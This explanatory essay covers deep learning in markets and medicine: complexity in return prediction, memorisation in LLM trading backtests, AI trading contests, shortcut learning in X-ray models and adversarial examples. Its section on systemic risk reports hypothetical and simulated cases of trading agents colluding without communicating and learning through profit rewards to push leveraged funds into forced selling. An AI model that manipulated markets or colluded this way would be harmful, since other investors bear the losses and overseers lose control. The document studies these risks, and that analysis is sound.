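Engineers in other fields have often got better results by making networks bigger. In *The Virtue of Complexity*, a 2022 presentation, Bryan Kelly, of Yale and the investment firm AQR, contrasted this with the textbook advice to use as few parameters as possible. The language model GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, while the networks Kelly and his colleagues had used on share returns had over 30,000.

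Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, went much further, using a mathematical proof and tests on American data to argue that simple models greatly understate how predictable returns are, compared with models that have more parameters than observations. Their most striking example predicted the return of the whole stock market from 15 numbers, such as the ratio of dividends to prices. A program turned these into 12,000 numbers by combining them with random weights and taking the sines and cosines of the results. The model then learned a weight for each of the 12,000 from only twelve months of returns. It fitted those months perfectly and still predicted later ones well.

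Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, argues that the model had learned almost nothing from those twelve months. When a model of this kind has more weights than observations, its forecast is just a weighted average of the returns it trained on:

forecast = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₁₂r₁₂

The weight on each past return depends mainly on how similar conditions were then to conditions now. With thousands of random waves, the similarity is close to

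similarity = exp(−2 × distance²)

where the distance is between the 15 numbers then and now. Distances of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5 give similarities of 0.84, 0.28 and 0.01. A further step adjusts for how much the past months resemble one another.

Most of the 15 numbers change slowly, so the most similar month is usually a recent one. The model therefore gives the most weight to recent returns and tends to buy when the market has been rising, a strategy known as momentum. When the 15 numbers vary less, the distances shrink and the weights grow, so the model makes bigger bets. Nagel built this strategy directly, with weights that decline steadily going back over the last twelve months and shrink when the 15 numbers are volatile. It performed about as well as the model with 12,000 weights and accounted for most of that model's unusual profit.

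He then changed the data so that rises tended to be followed by falls. A model that learned from its data should have switched to betting against recent returns, but this one kept following them and lost money. In another test, he removed most of the useful information from the 15 numbers while leaving them as slow-moving and as volatile as before, and the profits hardly changed.

These tests are strong evidence that the model did well because momentum happened to work in that period, rather than because it had learned from past data. But the result applies most directly to very short training periods. With many decades of data, the same method could look for distant months that resembled the present and base its predictions on what happened next, although Nagel doubts that even several decades are enough for very complex patterns.

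Nagel reports that Buncic (2025) found no benefit from added complexity after averaging the forecasts from many random draws. Kelly and Malamud (2025) replied that an average of many simple models is in effect a complex model. Their reply doesn't address Nagel's objection, which concerns models so large that the averaging makes little difference.

### Predicting the next price move

There is much more data for forecasting prices over seconds. An exchange's order book lists all the offers to buy and sell a share at each price, and it may change thousands of times a day. Suppose the highest offer to buy is at $10.00, for 5,000 shares, and the lowest offer to sell is at $10.02, for 500 shares. Buyers will probably use up the 500 shares first, so the price is more likely to rise than fall.

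In 2019 Sirignano and Cont trained a network on billions of orders and trades in American shares. A single network trained on many companies predicted the next price move better than separate models for each company, and it also worked for companies that were not in the training data. Of all market prediction problems, this one is the most like speech recognition, because there are huge amounts of data and patterns carry over from one case to another.

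A trader can lose money even when the forecast is correct. If the two offers in the example both rise by one cent, a trader who bought at $10.02 can sell at only $10.01, because the gap between the buying and selling prices is larger than the rise. Briola, Bartolucci and Aste found in 2024 that accurate order-book forecasts for shares on the Nasdaq exchange did not necessarily give usable trading signals. A network also takes time to calculate its answer, so a faster competitor may get to the 500 shares first.

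Order-book forecasts are easier to use in trade execution, which means carrying out an order already decided on. A pension fund that wants to buy 100,000 shares has to pay trading costs anyway, so a forecast only has to help it choose better times to buy. Saving one cent per share would save the fund $1,000. In 2017 the Financial Times reported that JPMorgan was using a system called LOXM to execute clients' orders in European shares. LOXM had learned from past and simulated trades, and the bank said it got better prices than older methods. Outsiders can't easily check such claims, and past data don't show how other traders would have responded to orders that nobody placed.

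### What happened to real funds

The returns of funds that invest real money already include costs, so they avoid some of the weaknesses of backtests. Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026), in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, studied the performance of American hedge funds that use AI. They went through the strategy descriptions of 7,896 funds and labelled a fund AI-driven only if its description explicitly mentioned using AI techniques to make predictions and trading signals.

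Before 2017, these funds earned about 0.5 percentage points more per month than other hedge funds, or about six points a year, according to NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026). Afterwards, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The advantage faded at about the time Knight wrote about the hope for million-dollar trades.

Even the funds that had adopted AI early lost their lead, which is evidence against the idea that late imitators simply dragged down the average. The decline is consistent with rivals learning to find the same patterns, though other changes in markets could also have caused it. The funds could still have made money, since the comparison is with other hedge funds, and they might still have an advantage too small to detect in the data.

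Comparing funds within the same firm is more favourable to AI. AI-driven funds earned about 0.35 percentage points more per month than other funds run by the same adviser, so it is less likely that their better results came only from being run by better firms. But the two kinds of fund may also trade in different markets, as AI-driven funds mostly follow broad strategies in assets that are easy to buy and sell.

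AI-driven funds are still a small part of the hedge fund industry. They made up about 2.7% of the hedge funds studied in 2023 and managed about $12 billion in 2024. Funds that mentioned AI didn't attract extra money unless they had good returns.

These figures are an uncertain guide to deep learning. "AI-driven" also covers other kinds of machine learning, and a fund's description may not match what it does. Hedge funds also choose whether to report to the databases that researchers use. Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund, known for its extraordinary returns, invests mainly for the firm's own staff and has no need to advertise its methods. If the most successful users of deep learning are equally secretive, the study understates what the technology can do. Leaving out funds that failed and stopped reporting would make the results look too good.

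### Mutual funds that agree with a network

More positive evidence comes from mutual funds, which must disclose their holdings. Hu, Rohrer and Zhang (2025), in *Active Machine-Learning-Based Trading and Mutual Fund Performance*, trained a deep network on financial data, company filings, transcripts of earnings calls and 697 million news articles. They measured how closely each fund's choices matched the network's forecasts. The tenth of funds that matched most closely outperformed the tenth that matched least closely by 2.4% to 3.0% a year after adjusting for risk, and the gap was larger in recent years.

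However, these funds may not have been using deep learning. A manager could choose the same shares by reading company accounts. The funds that best matched the network also traded relatively little, although following such a network closely normally requires frequent trading. Their lower fees account for part of the gap. Hu and colleagues did find that fund companies with more AI specialists tended to match the network better, as did a small group of funds that described themselves as using AI, so some funds probably do benefit from these methods. At the least, the study shows that the network's forecasts contained information that real funds could profit from, with their managers' help.

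### Language models remember what happened

A backtest is fair only if the model uses nothing that was unknown at the time. Breaking this rule is called look-ahead bias. For example, a test might use a company's corrected profits instead of the wrong figures investors saw. Engineers can avoid this by keeping dated copies of their data, but they can't remove what a language model has already learned. A model asked today how it would have traded in March 2020 already has information about how markets fell that month, according to a 2026 Bloomberg report in ThinkAdvisor.

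*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on five trading systems built on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. It compared their results in the middle six months of 2021 with those in the second half of 2024. The market rose by about 13% to 14% in both periods, but the systems' returns were 50% to 72% lower in 2024 and their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower.

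Each system was tested in only one period before the cutoff and one after, so luck or other differences between the periods could explain part of the fall. Li and colleagues say the later returns collapsed to "a statistical zero", which seems too strong for systems that kept between 28% and 50% of their earlier returns.

But further experiments support their explanation. The researchers asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 about 2,000 past market events, such as Nvidia's closing price on a certain day. With some credit for near misses, average scores ranged from 85% for prices to 93% for the effects of events. The models had clearly memorised a lot of market history. In another experiment, the researchers altered the news, prices and indicators that the trading systems received. The systems still made the same prediction in 69% to 82% of cases. Some of the changes may not have justified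 a different prediction, but we would also expect systems that rely partly on memory to repeat their predictions.

Students of Michael Sury, who teaches finance at the University of Texas, ran into the same problem. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, he describes a strategy that "predicted" Nvidia's rise in 2023 almost perfectly but failed when tested on the period after the model's training data ended.

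Li and colleagues propose having the language model write the code for a trading rule, which then makes decisions using only current data. This should help, although the model could still choose rules that worked in the period covered by its training data. Sury prefers to use language models to measure something other than future prices, such as whether a manager's prepared remarks contradict the answers given later in the same call. He acknowledges that some bias may remain, because the model may have been trained on commentary about whether the manager was telling the truth.

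### Alpha Arena

Trading in live markets avoids the problem, because a model's training data can't include future prices. In autumn 2025 the startup Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies in a contest called Alpha Arena. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* reports that four lost money. Qwen3 Max won with about $12,200, according to ForkLog, while GPT-5 lost roughly 60% of its money.

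Eight models then traded American technology shares for two weeks in four simultaneous contests with different instructions. Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and together the models lost about a third of their money. Grok 4.20 had the best result, making 158 trades in a contest where it could see how its rivals were doing. Qwen made 1,418 trades under the same instructions. At $2 a trade, costs would have been $2,836 for Qwen, more than a quarter of its starting money, and $316 for Grok.

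The losses are good evidence that these models, used in this way, traded too much and took too much risk. Two weeks is much too short to find out whether any of them can pick shares. Even an excellent trader with a Sharpe ratio of 1 would finish a two-week period with a loss about 42% of the time. The usual statistical test for skill requires a record of about

years needed ≈ (2 / Sharpe ratio)²

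which is four years for a Sharpe ratio of 1 and sixteen for 0.5. Running more contests at the same time doesn't help much, because all the models were trading similar shares during the same two weeks.

Winning such a contest is even weaker evidence of skill. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 trading contests between AI models, and at least one model made money in each. If eight models each had an independent 50% chance of making a profit, at least one would do so by luck alone in more than 99% of contests. The typical model made money in only two of the 11 contests.

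Newer models have done somewhat better in a different kind of test. Klement's *AI cannot pick stocks* describes a Tsinghua University study in which ten models traded Chinese shares on historical data up to April 2026. The researchers removed company names and other identifying details so that the models couldn't rely on memorized outcomes. Five models beat the market index. Qwen 3.6 Plus gained 85.3%, compared with 36.9% for the index, while Kimi lost 24.2%.

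To measure stock-picking, the researchers then subtracted the part of each return that came from general features of the shares, such as company size. After this subtraction, Claude Opus 4.7 had a gain of 0.2%, and all the other models had losses. So the high returns probably came from holding the right broad types of shares at the right time, which could be skill but is hard to tell from luck over such a period.

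Nof1 has been preparing a second season of Alpha Arena, in which the models can search the web, use more data and reason for longer. Its founder, Jay Azhang, told Bloomberg that language models can't make money by themselves and need a sophisticated system around them. He sells such systems, but Alpha Arena's results so far are consistent with his view.

Public contests may also be the wrong place to look for successful AI trading. In *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*, on the blog magis, Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, writes that the public trading bots he has followed are indistinguishable from random. He points out that professional funds also work on combining positions and keeping trading costs down, often with unpublished methods. Anyone who found a profitable way to trade with language models would have good reason to keep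 it secret, since imitators would compete for the same profits.

For now, the funds that talk about their work mostly describe using language models as research assistants. According to Sury, Man Group's AlphaGPT drafts explanations for trades and looks for oddities in unusual data sources. At Bridgewater, a portfolio manager has to approve any trade the system suggests.

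## What could go wrong when many trading systems learn at once?

When one fund's model trades badly, the fund's investors lose money. The damage can spread if many systems trade in the same market, because each system's orders change the prices that the others respond to. Economists and central bankers worry that systems with similar models will all sell together, that learning systems will settle on collusive prices without communicating, and that a system will learn to increase market stress because doing so is profitable.

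Jonathan Hall (2024) discussed all of these possibilities in a speech, *Monsters in the deep*. Hall, a former trader, is a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system. As a thought experiment about what firms might build, he imagined "deep trading agents", neural networks that choose trades and carry them out. He said he was not describing anything he saw in markets at the time. As he understood it, firms used deep learning to look for trading signals, then built those signals into simpler and more predictable programs. He also cited a Dutch regulator's survey, which found that trading firms used machine learning widely but relied mostly on regression rather than neural networks.

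### Selling together

Herding can happen without AI when funds have borrowed to buy the same shares. Suppose ten funds each hold $500 million of the same shares, financed with $100 million of the fund's own money and $400 million of loans. Each fund's holdings are then five times its own money, the most its lenders allow.

1. Bad news lowers the price by 4%. Each fund's shares are now worth $480 million, which leaves it with $80 million of its own.
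2. Its lenders now allow it to hold only $400 million of shares, so it sells $80 million.
3. Together the ten funds sell $800 million, which we can suppose lowers the price by another 2%.
4. That loss forces each fund to sell another $32 million, which lowers the price again.

Each round is smaller than the one before, and the price ends up about 7% lower instead of 4%. With twenty such funds, it would end up about 14% lower. If the funds held different shares, one fund's sales would not force the others to sell.

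Hall argues that deep trading agents would make funds more alike. Investors move their money to whatever performs best, so a successful design would displace its rivals. As more money follows one strategy, the profit per dollar shrinks, and funds borrow more to keep their returns up. Hall compares this to Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel laureates among its founders, which nearly collapsed in 1998 after Russia's financial crisis. Other firms had been hiring mathematicians to make similar trades. Hall also thinks that human traders differ partly because none of them can take in all the available information. Agents able to take it all in might reach the same conclusion.

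He called this an intuition and said it might be wrong. Agents trained on different data, or for different time horizons, could keep the market as varied as it is now, and new models might increase variety at first.

The best available data on real funds are evidence against Hall's intuition. Chen, Sialm and Xu, whose study of hedge funds found that the advantage of AI-driven funds had faded, also measured how closely funds' returns moved together. A correlation of 0 means that two funds' returns don't tend to rise and fall together, and 1 means that they move in step. The average correlation was 0.021 between AI-driven funds and 0.124 between other funds in the same strategy category, according to NBER.

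To see what the difference means, take n equally volatile funds and compare the volatility of their average return with that of a single fund:

ratio = √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × correlation)

For 100 funds, the AI-driven funds' correlation of 0.021 gives a ratio of 0.18, compared with 0.36 for a correlation of 0.124, so their gains and losses cancel out much more. If the correlation rose to 0.6 in a crisis, the ratio would be 0.78 and most of this cancellation would be lost.

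There are good reasons to think correlations could rise like this. The study's fund data run from 2005 to 2024, so ordinary months greatly outnumber crisis months. Monthly returns can also hide an hour in which everybody sold. Above all, funds that choose different trades in calm markets may have similar rules for exiting those trades. Hall points out that similar stop-loss limits, which make a trader sell after a certain loss, can make otherwise different traders behave the same way. He also mentions flash crashes, in which high-frequency trading firms have set off self-reinforcing waves of selling.

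In August 2007, many American funds that chose shares with statistical models lost heavily within a few days, while the market as a whole moved much less. Khandani and Lo, who reconstructed the episode, thought the most likely cause was one or more large funds selling their holdings in a hurry, which hurt other funds with similar holdings. The episode is evidence that trades shared by many funds can suddenly lose money, although those funds were not using deep learning in today's sense.

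### Colluding without communicating

Traders with private information about a share face a dilemma, because buying it raises the price they pay. Suppose a share trades at $100 and two traders know it will be worth $110 tomorrow. Every 1,000 shares they buy between them raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price.

| | Shares bought | Final price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 2,500 each | $105.00 | $12,500 each |
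| Both compete | 3,333 each | $106.67 | $11,111 each |
| One cheats while the other holds back | 3,750 and 2,500 | $106.25 | $14,063 and $9,375 |

The two traders earn the most as a pair if both hold back, but in a single round each would earn more by cheating. If they meet repeatedly, they can deter cheating by holding back as long as the price stays at $105 and competing for two rounds whenever it goes higher. Cheating then gains a trader $1,563 once but costs $1,389 in each of the next two rounds, so it doesn't pay. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy. The traders don't need to communicate, because each can detect cheating from the price.

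*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2024) tests whether programs can learn to collude by themselves. In its simulated market, a few informed traders know an asset's value, and other investors trade for unrelated reasons, some of them at random. A market maker sets the price after seeing the combined orders, without knowing who placed which. The informed traders are programs that learn by trial and error, with no way to communicate and no instructions to cooperate.

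The programs use Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. For each situation, a program keeps a table with an estimate of how much profit each possible order will bring in the long run. After each round, it updates the estimate for the order it has just tried:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (profit + discounted value of the next situation − old estimate)

When there was little random trading, the programs learned price-trigger strategies. Hall reports that in some of the simulated markets, they earned almost as much as a full cartel would.

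Heavy random trading makes price triggers useless, because a price of $106.25 could result from someone else's order. The programs still earned more than competitors would, but this time because they learned badly. Suppose a program correctly estimates that a large order earns $12,000 on average and a small one $11,000. Then random trading moves the price against it, and a large order loses $8,000. With a learning rate of 0.1, and ignoring the value of the next situation, the new estimate for a large order is 12,000 + 0.1 × (−8,000 − 12,000) = $10,000. The program now chooses small orders, and if it has stopped experimenting, it never corrects its estimate for large ones.

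Good luck doesn't have the same lasting effect. If the large order had earned $32,000, the estimate would have risen to $14,000, and the program would have kept placing large orders until ordinary results brought the estimate back down. Random price moves also affect large orders most, because the size of the order multiplies the effect of the move. The programs therefore tend to become too cautious. Because they all make the same mistake, they all hold back and together earn more than they would by competing.

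Other investors lose in both cases. In the example, the price moves only halfway to the share's true value under collusion, compared with two-thirds of the way under competition, so anyone selling that day gets $1.67 less per share. Hall says that prices in the simulations were also less informative and the market was less liquid, meaning it was harder to trade without moving the price.

These programs differ greatly from real trading firms. They used tables instead of deep networks, and learners of this kind may need millions of rounds in a market whose rules never change. Only a few programs took part, and they all learned in the same way. A real cartel is harder to sustain with more members, and in the example an outsider who discovered the true value could buy at $105 and take some of the profit.

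Better technology would probably affect the two kinds of collusion differently. Excessive caution costs each firm money, so a firm with good statisticians would keep testing larger orders and might correct the mistake. Price-trigger strategies are rational, and more capable agents might learn them faster and in noisier markets.

There is some evidence from outside finance that algorithmic collusion occurs in real markets as well as in simulations. Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available. Where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose only if both had apparently adopted the software. The researchers had to infer from price patterns which stations used it, and petrol stations have far fewer competitors than most traders in large company shares.

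### Profiting from stress

In Hall's most alarming scenario, an agent studies other traders instead of the value of companies. Many human traders do this, trying to work out who will soon have to sell so that they can sell first. High-frequency programs already try to predict other traders' next orders, though Hall says they have not historically relied on deep learning.

Suppose instead that the ten funds' lenders enforce the borrowing limit only once the price has fallen by 4%, from $100 to $96. Bad news has already lowered the price to $97. An agent borrows four million shares and sells them at an average of $96.50, which pushes the price to $96. The funds now have to sell, and the price falls to about $93. The agent buys the shares back at an average of $93.50 and makes $12 million. If the agent had done nothing, the price would have stayed at $97 and the funds would have kept their shares.

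If the agent's training rewards profit, and selling into a fall has been profitable, training will make it more likely to sell into the next one, even if it doesn't understand what a crisis is. On an ordinary day, when no fund is near its limit, the same agent might trade harmlessly, so people couldn't spot the danger from its normal trading record.

Hall cites no experiment in which an agent learned to do this, so the evidence is weaker than it is for collusion. Crises are rare, so an agent would have few real ones to learn from. It would more likely learn this in a simulated market, where developers can run thousands of crises, or gradually through live trading. But agents would have an incentive to do it, as human traders do, which is one reason for the laws against market manipulation. Hall is cautiously optimistic that firms could train agents to follow such rules.

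### What the central banks have observed

In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, the journalist Les Commons reports in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. He named herding as a potential risk. In November 2026, he warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. This warning about possible future risks is compatible with his 2025 statement, which described the risk at that time.

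Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in *Agents of change* (June 2026) that AI agents could amplify volatility if they responded similarly to the same triggers, especially if their objectives had drifted from what their developers intended. But she said the evidence suggested that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research.

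Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) describes how the Bank in April rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank is also running simulated markets with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements, in which AI agents manage portfolios, to find out which features of the agents' design lead to herding. Researchers can give every agent the same model and then repeat the run with different ones, which they can't do in a real market. The results will still depend on how realistically the simulation represents other market participants.

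Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, also raised the possibility of herding, collusion and manipulation by self-learning algorithms in his November speech, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (Barr, 2026). CNA reports that 87% of the people the Federal Reserve surveyed for its latest stability report named AI as a salient risk. Their worries included cyberattacks, the financing of AI companies and a fall in share prices, so the figure is weak evidence about the risk from trading agents.

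Ten days later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described actual market stress that people, rather than AI agents, appear to have caused. Hedge funds with borrowed money were making similar trades in several countries' government bonds. Market participants told the Bank that funds cutting their positions had contributed to a rise in French borrowing costs. The effects on other markets were limited. The Bank also wrote that recent incidents had shown how difficult AI agents are to control, individually and in groups, but it linked this mainly to cyberattacks and operational failures.

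The Bank's committee thinks the use of such agents in systemically important financial functions is limited so far, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). In an October survey of British financial firms, 80% of those that answered in full used agents to support human decisions, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The survey had 105 full responses, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), so 2% is about two firms. It also covered all of finance rather than trading alone.

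So the increase in warnings doesn't mean there is more evidence that trading agents are causing harm. But the lack of harm so far isn't very reassuring, because AI-driven funds are still too small a part of the market for us to learn from them what would happen if most of it worked the same way.

### How quickly automation can lose money

Breeden doubts that a person can realistically approve everything an agent does. Even when people are watching, they may not be able to stop a fault quickly enough, as happened at the trading firm Knight Capital on 1 August 2012. That failure involved ordinary code written by people, not deep learning.

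According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, the firm had installed new software on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still contained an old function that the firm no longer used. The new software reused the signal that had once switched this function on, so when the market opened, the eighth server started sending orders. It didn't stop, because the program's check for completed orders no longer worked with the old function.

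In about 45 minutes, the firm made about four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost more than $460 million. Its computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the firm had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. During the trading, engineers removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse. Within a week, the firm needed $400 million from outside investors to survive.

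Knight Capital's engineers could at least look for a mistake in readable code. If a trained network started placing harmful orders, there might be no faulty line of code to find, and a firm that waited for an explanation before switching it off could lose a lot of money.

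## Why do these systems fail in ways their tests did not show?

Knight Capital lost its money because its engineers installed software incorrectly, but a neural network can fail even when engineers install it correctly and test it on thousands of new cases. The network may have learned a shortcut that keeps its test score high until the data change, as they do in markets. Even a test set that resembles real use can miss deliberate changes to the input, and an average score can hide poor results for a group of patients.

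### The X-ray model that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a convolutional network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana.

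The model was no better at ranking patients within Mount Sinai (AUC 0.805) or within NIH (0.733) than it was in Indiana. The combined figure was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH ones.

The AUC is the probability that a model scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one. In about 73% of these pairs, the sick patient came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH, so a model could rank them correctly just by recognising the hospital. In another 25%, both patients came from the same hospital, so such a model would have to guess and would be right half the time. Its AUC would therefore be about 0.73 + 0.25/2, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried a rule that ignored the X-ray and used only each hospital's pneumonia rate, and its AUC was 0.861.

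A network that the researchers trained to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH X-rays. It partly used a metal token that staff place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. But covering the token would not have solved the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

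That doesn't prove the pneumonia model used this information. To find out, Zech and colleagues put together five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each institution. In every set 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only their distribution between the two places differed:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the same two places | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
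| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more accurately pneumonia could be predicted from the hospital alone, the better the model did on the ordinary test and the worse it did in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise, since only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia, but we would expect this pattern if the model were using a shortcut.

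Training a model at the hospital that will use it doesn't remove the risk. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department had portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network told their X-rays apart without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a model could also use the type of scanner as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. The researchers noticed the scanner difference only when they looked through the images afterwards.

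Two easy checks would have revealed the inflated score before anyone tried the model in Indiana: calculating the AUC separately for each hospital, and testing how well a rule performs using only the hospital.

### COVID-19 models and the limits of outside tests

The COVID-19 models of 2020 could use an even stronger shortcut. A typical training set took its COVID-19 X-rays from publications and websites and all its other X-rays from NIH, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained some models on one such dataset and others on a dataset from a single region of Spain, then tested each model on both.

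DeGrave and colleagues found that the AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 in one direction and from 0.995 to 0.70 in the other. Since guessing gives 0.5, the models lost roughly half or more of their advantage over guessing. The gap remained when the researchers counted only X-rays on which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so any infected patients with normal-looking lungs in the Spanish collection do not fully explain it. Simpler networks had the same problem.

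The researchers also edited the pictures, in one case swapping the left-right markers between a picture of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it. The model's estimate of the chance that the uninfected patient had COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%, although nothing in the lungs had changed. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had such a large effect.

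Testing a model on data from other hospitals, known as external validation, would have shown that these models were much less accurate than they seemed. But it can't reveal a shortcut that also works at those hospitals. In both collections, patients' shoulders were positioned differently in COVID-19 X-rays than in the others, so even the AUC of 0.76 may come partly from posture. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of the disease.

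Researchers can also look for shortcuts before they train a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that test whether a property such as sharpness or contrast is enough to tell positive images from negative ones. The networks found both shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely used public collection, but neither in three collections compiled by medical professionals. This method can find only the shortcuts that researchers think to test for.

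### Equal scores, different networks

In the X-ray studies, using the shortcut improved the test score, so training favoured it. Sometimes the shortcut and the real sign give equally good scores. Suppose every diseased eye in the training and test sets has small bleeds and was photographed with a camera that adds a yellow tint, while no healthy eye has either. A network that relies on the bleeds and one that relies on the tint will both score 100%. If a clinic then buys a camera without the tint, the first network will still work, but the second will miss every case. Which network the engineers get may depend on the random starting weights.

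D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem underspecification. To measure it, they trained 50 copies of a network on ImageNet that differed only in such random choices. They did the same with 30 copies of a larger network, which had first learned from a much bigger collection of about 300 million photographs. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets:

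| Test photographs | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Very low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Familiar objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies scored almost identically on ordinary photographs, but on pixelated ones the scores of the smaller network's copies varied more than twenty times as much. A copy's score on the ordinary test barely predicted its score on the damaged photographs, so engineers could not have picked the most robust copy by choosing the one with the best ordinary score.

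The larger network was much more accurate under all these conditions, which is good evidence that size and more data help. But its copies still differed, and on low-contrast photographs they differed more than the smaller network's copies did. It is hard to know whether this is true of today's largest models, because training one costs so much that hardly anyone could afford to make fifty copies to compare.

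The same thing happened with medical models. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network for diabetic eye disease on data similar to those in Google's earlier study. The copies' AUCs were similar on the standard test set but varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. A clinic using that type of camera could not tell from the standard test scores whether it had installed one of the worse copies.

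Another test used a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records. The timing of blood tests in these records partly reflects doctors' suspicions, as the number of tests does in Deep Patient's data. When the researchers shifted the recorded times, the copies became less accurate, but by different amounts. The shift also changed two copies' decisions, mostly for different patients. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test. So when underspecification is the main problem, engineers may be able to keep a model from relying on a bad cue without making it less accurate.

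To find underspecification, developers have to train several copies of a model and test each under conditions likely to arise in the clinic, such as a new camera or a different testing schedule. A good result from one copy doesn't show that other copies trained the same way will also do well.

### Many small changes that add up

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make a network misclassify a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for people to notice. Many of these altered pictures, called adversarial examples, also fooled networks that had a different design or had been trained on different pictures. In a famous case from 2014, a network that had correctly classified a photograph of a panda labelled it a gibbon with more than 99% confidence after such a change.

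Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, where the panda appeared, explain how imperceptible changes can have such a large effect. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of 10,000 inputs, and the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign, is 0.01. Someone raises every input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change moves the score in the same direction, by 0.01 × 0.01 on average, so the total is:

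10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1

If the score is the logarithm of the odds, a move from −0.5 to 0.5 raises the probability from 38% to 62%. A colour photograph of 200 by 200 pixels has 120,000 inputs, so with weights of the same size the score would move by 12, enough to raise a probability from 0.2% to 99.8%.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight were 0.01 or −0.01, random changes would typically move the score by only √10,000 × 0.0001, or 0.01, a hundredth as much. A network can therefore do well on grainy photographs and still have this weakness. Testers have to search for the most harmful changes to find the weakness.

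Experiments support the idea that simple weighted sums are vulnerable. One such model confused handwritten 3s and 7s in 1.6% of cases, and in 99% after Goodfellow and colleagues altered the images. A neural network got 89.4% of altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The changes were visible, but people could still read the digits.

It is less clear whether the same explanation holds for deep networks. If a network's neurons output zero for negative sums, its possible inputs divide into many regions, and within each region the network behaves like a weighted sum. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that adversarial changes usually cross into other regions, and cross more of them than random changes do. It concludes that this refutes a basic assumption of the explanation. The small effects could still add up if neighbouring regions had similar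 weights, so the explanation may be partly right. According to *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), Tanay and Griffin also objected that some linear models have no adversarial examples, and Nakkiran suggested that some examples result from limited data, overfitting or wrong labels.

The most direct remedy is to include altered images in the training data. This reduced Goodfellow and colleagues' error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, and the network also did slightly better on normal digits. But they tested the network with the same kind of change they had used in training, so the result is weak evidence that it would resist other kinds. When the network was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

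Adversarial examples are very unlikely to arise by chance, so they hardly affect the accuracy of a system that nobody is trying to deceive. They matter when someone would gain by causing a mistake, for example by submitting an altered scan with an insurance claim or placing orders to mislead a rival's trading model.

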